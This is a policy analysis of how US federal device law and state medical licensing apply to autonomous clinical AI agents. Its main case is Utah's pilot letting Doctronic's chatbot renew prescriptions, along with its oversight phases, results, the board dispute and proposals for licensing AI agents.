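Most of the duties described so far apply to an agent only if it is a device. Some developers argue that software that does a doctor's job is practising medicine, which states regulate. Each state licenses its doctors and nurses, decides what they may do and disciplines those who fall below the standard of care.

FDA authority over devices and state licensing of clinicians rarely conflict over a scalpel, because a company makes it and a surgeon decides where to cut. They can conflict over an agent that decides whether a patient should stay on a drug and then sends the prescription to a pharmacy, because the agent is both the product and the decision-maker.

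### The practice-of-medicine limit

Section 1006 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act stops the FDA from using the Act to interfere when a health care practitioner prescribes or administers a legally marketed device to a patient, for any condition, within a legitimate practitioner-patient relationship. A cardiologist can therefore use a device for a purpose not on its label. The FDA can still restrict a device's sale, distribution or labelling as part of authorisation, and companies may not promote unapproved uses.

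Section 1006 protects practitioners, not manufacturers, and covers only devices that are already legally on the market. The developer of the heart-failure agent could not use it to avoid authorisation, even if every patient's cardiologist had prescribed the agent. To fall outside the FDA's authority, the developer would have to show that the agent is not a device.

An agent with FDA authorisation to change doses could still be unusable in a state that reserves that decision to a licensed person. In their analysis of UpDoc's clearance, McGuireWoods' lawyers expect clinical AI to remain a support tool for clinicians, partly because of state rules on who may practise medicine.

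### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

In October 2025 Utah agreed to let a chatbot made by Doctronic, a telehealth company, renew prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can relax state rules for one company at a time to learn whether the rules need changing. The agency that enforces those rules must agree.

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite the word "Draft" in its title, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules on unlicensed practice and telehealth against the renewals. The software did not receive a medical licence. Federal law still applies in full, and Doctronic must obtain any federal permission it needs.

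The division also promises not to discipline a physician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. This is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as unchanged. Patients can still sue for malpractice.

To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. Doctronic's software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and any blood tests the patient should have had. It either approves a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It can renew about 190 drugs, including furosemide, a diuretic for heart failure, but it cannot adjust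 a patient's furosemide as the heart-failure agent would.

Physicians review less as the pilot goes on:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, a physician checks every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month.

Utah later tightened the first step by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs before that group can advance. Even if 250 renewals produced no serious errors, the true serious-error rate could be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Utah also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

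### Results so far

Doctronic's physicians reviewed the first five months of renewals, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported the results. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review each case agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When that physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time.

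The 97% figure is generous. The first physician questioned nine of every 100 recommended renewals, and the second reviewed those nine and approved six. Nobody reported a second review of the other 91, which might have produced new objections. *Healthcare AI*, a set of State of Utah slides for the medical licensing board, gives a fairer comparison, reporting that physicians agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other.

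The software passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, and the reviewers thought 31% of these escalations were too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more cases. That would make it more useful, but the earlier results would apply to a more cautious version. The agreement anticipates regular updates but doesn't specify which ones need a fresh review.

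The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. An outside team found vulnerabilities when it deliberately attacked the system, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The state has since begun an independent review, which matters because the published agreement rates come from the company's own doctors.

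Doctronic's agreement lists the measures to track but sets no minimum scores, whereas a later pilot with Legion Health does. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's software must agree with physicians more than 98% of the time in its first 250 cases and more than 99% in the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of both thresholds if the two companies measure agreement with physicians in the same way.

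### The dispute with the medical board

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also objected that the state had not consulted it. The board's chair, Alan Smith, later pointed out that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

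The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a physician still reviewed every renewal. Physicians review every renewal only in the first phase, so the second point answers the board only until that phase ends. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) criticised the plan on this point in May, warning that human review would become episodic. The American College of Physicians (2026) also called for stronger safeguards.

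Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, was more favourable. Mello (2026), in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, described the safeguards as meaningful. (Mello also appears on the state's list of healthcare AI advisers.)

The board and the AI office have since set up a joint working group, and Utah has moved on to harder tasks. One newer pilot lets Nolla Health's software diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it, with two physicians approving each prescription at first. Doctronic's initial term ran to October 2026. Late that month, the office's FAQ still described any extension as a decision the office had to make.

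### What the FDA has done about it

The FDA has not publicly tried to stop the pilot. In January it declined to comment, saying the matter was outside its purview, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, said the agency might defer to the state, as it has with medical marijuana, or might eventually require authorisation.

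By July an FDA spokesperson would say only that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and wanted to encourage innovation while keeping patients safe. Doctronic's executives regard their software as part of state-regulated medical practice and would not say whether they had approached the FDA, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

Utah can waive its own rules but cannot decide whether the software is a device under federal law. In the pilot's first phase, a physician reviews each recommendation before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, so the developer could at least argue for the decision support exclusion. In the second phase, the prescription reaches the pharmacy before a physician reviews it, and that argument no longer works. When Utah allows a group of drugs to advance to the second phase, it may therefore be moving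 the software into a category that needs FDA authorisation.

### Bills to let AI systems prescribe

The Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238) would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. The state concerned would have to permit this, and the FDA would have to approve, clear or otherwise authorise the system. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

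The bill's best feature is that it requires permission from both the FDA and the state. The FDA would assess the product, and each state would still decide whether software may prescribe there. Doctronic has only state permission, and UpDoc has only FDA permission.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states had introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI. Its health policy director, Adam Meier, attributes most of the opposition to health workers' economic fears. Those fears may explain some of the opposition, but the medical board's concern about blood thinners would be just as valid if no doctor stood to lose income.

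Other states are using temporary waivers instead. The law firm Hooper Lundy says that Arizona, Delaware and Texas have active programmes and that authority over clinical AI in those states is unsettled.

A federal law could override these state experiments. *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence* (Shachar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress has twice removed such provisions, including a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, from larger bills. The White House then tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. Alon Bergman, a health economist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that an executive order alone cannot override state law and that Congress should override it only if it also sets a real federal standard.

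### Licensing an agent like a clinician

Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed such a standard in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published in *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman explained it in an interview with Penn LDI, Penn's health policy institute. Eric Bressman and colleagues had made a similar proposal in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), which Penn LDI also summarised.

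| | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | Bressman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Match the median recent human score on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, plus any relevant specialty exams | Pass national tests of predefined abilities |
| Supervised practice | Treat a set number of patients in the clinic, with clinicians reviewing cases | Complete a "residency" at an accredited health system |
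| Licence | Defined tasks in a particular setting | Defined tasks, patients and degree of autonomy |
| Re-examination | Renewal every one or two years, with monitoring in between | Updated tests every year, plus reports on clinical performance |
| Who decides | A new office in the federal health department, paid for by developers' fees | Ideally a federal digital licensing board, with roles for the FDA and state medical boards |

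Bergman's example is a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. A licensed agent there might take histories and recommend next steps, but could not prescribe without a clinician. That limit is stricter than the last two phases of Utah's pilot. Bergman argues that helping existing clinicians work faster cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, so some agents will eventually have to work with little supervision.

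The exam is the least useful part of the proposal because a model's exam score is weak evidence of how a finished agent will perform. Supervised practice with the patients the agent will treat would be far more informative.

The comparison with doctors is weakest on re-examination. An agent could be running on a different foundation model within months of passing an exam, while a doctor would be much the same. A licence for an agent would therefore also need rules about which updates require a new test.

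Under Bressman's proposal, a board could put an agent on probation, require a fix or revoke its licence, and would publish its actions. Suspending an agent would also have larger consequences than suspending a doctor, because it could interrupt care at hundreds of clinics on the same day. Leaving the agent in service could spread the same mistake just as widely.

Bressman and colleagues propose holding developers liable when an agent works more autonomously, and the supervising clinician and institution liable for functions under closer supervision. This would partly meet provider groups' requests to the FDA, which Vaidya reported. It also seems fairer than naming a physician on a prescription they never saw.

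### Could the FDA license agents itself?

The FDA's idea of "competency-based" testing draws on proposals like these. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and others fear confusion between regulators.

The objection is weaker for testing than for licensing. The FDA already has to decide whether a device is safe and effective for its intended use. If that use is deciding when to renew a blood thinner, the agency can reasonably ask how well the software does it. Testing the software doesn't stop any doctor from treating a patient, so section 1006 doesn't seem to prevent it.

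The FDA cannot give software the right to prescribe where state law reserves that right to people, and an ordinary device authorisation does not expire every two years. The agency could probably use exams and supervised practice as evidence under its current powers, but a system of renewable licences to practise that overrode state law would need an act of Congress.

In one of the long-term options in Utah officials' slides, the FDA would evaluate an agent's training, and the state would then monitor a "digital residency" and handle enforcement. This would use each regulator's existing strengths, though an agent's maker might have to satisfy 50 different state residency programmes.

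### Systems that hospitals build for themselves

A hospital could also build the heart-failure agent itself and use it only on its own patients. FDA regulations exempt licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers if they make devices solely for use in their own practice. Only those who must register have to file a 510(k), so these practitioners do not. It is unclear whether a hospital system with thousands of staff can rely on an exemption written for individual practitioners.

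Two precedents point in opposite directions on whether the FDA can regulate agents that hospitals build themselves. Since 2000 the FDA has applied manufacturers' rules to hospitals that reprocess single-use devices for another patient. But when the agency tried to regulate tests that laboratories design and run themselves, a federal court in Texas struck down the rule in March 2025 because it found that such tests are professional services, not devices. A hospital could make the same argument about its agent, but it would be harder to win for software because Congress has specified which software functions the device definition excludes.

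In its response to the White House's AI action plan, UC San Diego complained that the FDA's non-binding guidance had left health systems unsure which tools are devices and reluctant to adopt any that lack FDA authorisation. It added that researchers can face more scrutiny than vendors of electronic health records for equivalent software. UC Health's *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026) asked the federal health department for supervised trial programmes.

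Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, wants Congress to write a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use. In an opinion piece in *JAMA Health Forum*, he argued that the government should regulate these systems, but not as commercial devices. Three experts backed the plan in RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

There are good reasons to treat these centres differently. Their developers work alongside the people who use the software and can see what happens to patients. They can also change the software quickly when a laboratory alters its reports. A commercial manufacturer often has none of these advantages.

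The boundary of the lighter rules for hospital-built agents is hard to draw. An academic centre might share its agent with a small affiliated hospital that has nobody to check it, or license it to a company. If the lighter rules followed the software, developers would have a reason to launch products through a university partner. If the rules applied only within the centre, patients elsewhere would be better protected, but many of them would wait longer for a useful tool. A centre that judges its own agent has the same conflict of interest as a manufacturer. An outside check of serious errors would be worth keeping under any framework Congress chose.

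### The monitoring duties an agent would escape

If an agent is legally a device, calling it medical practice does not cancel its maker's duties, but the maker can avoid them as long as the FDA does not enforce them. The table compares the duties for an authorised device with what happens under Utah's agreement with Doctronic and in a hospital where the FDA does not intervene.

| Duty for an authorised device | Doctronic in Utah | A hospital's own agent |
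|---|---|---|
| Report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA | Reports adverse outcomes it learns of to the state | Hospital policy and any state patient-safety rules |
| Investigate complaints within a quality management system | Reports complaints to the state | Hospital policy |
| Tell the FDA about corrections that reduce a risk to health | No specific duty in the agreement | No equivalent under device law |
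| Carry out surveillance that the FDA orders or special controls require | The state can demand more safeguards or end the agreement | No equivalent under device law |

Even if the FDA regards the software as a device, a licensed practitioner who makes it solely for his or her own patients is exempt from filing the injury reports required of manufacturers. A hospital would still separately have to report deaths and serious injuries that involve devices, but it would first have to recognise that its own software is a device.

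Utah's arrangement has stricter reporting requirements than the general federal rules. Doctronic must report every month how often physicians agree with its software, which the FDA does not generally require. In the newer pilots that diagnose and treat patients, companies must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours and return to full physician review. Under federal rules, a device manufacturer usually has 30 days to report such an event.

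However, these duties come from agreements with individual companies and end when the agreements do. The reports also go to a state office instead of the FDA's national database. If Doctronic's software and a hospital's own agent made the same mistake because they used the same foundation model, Utah might learn only about Doctronic's case and the hospital only about its own. The manufacturer of an authorised device built on that model might not learn about either case.
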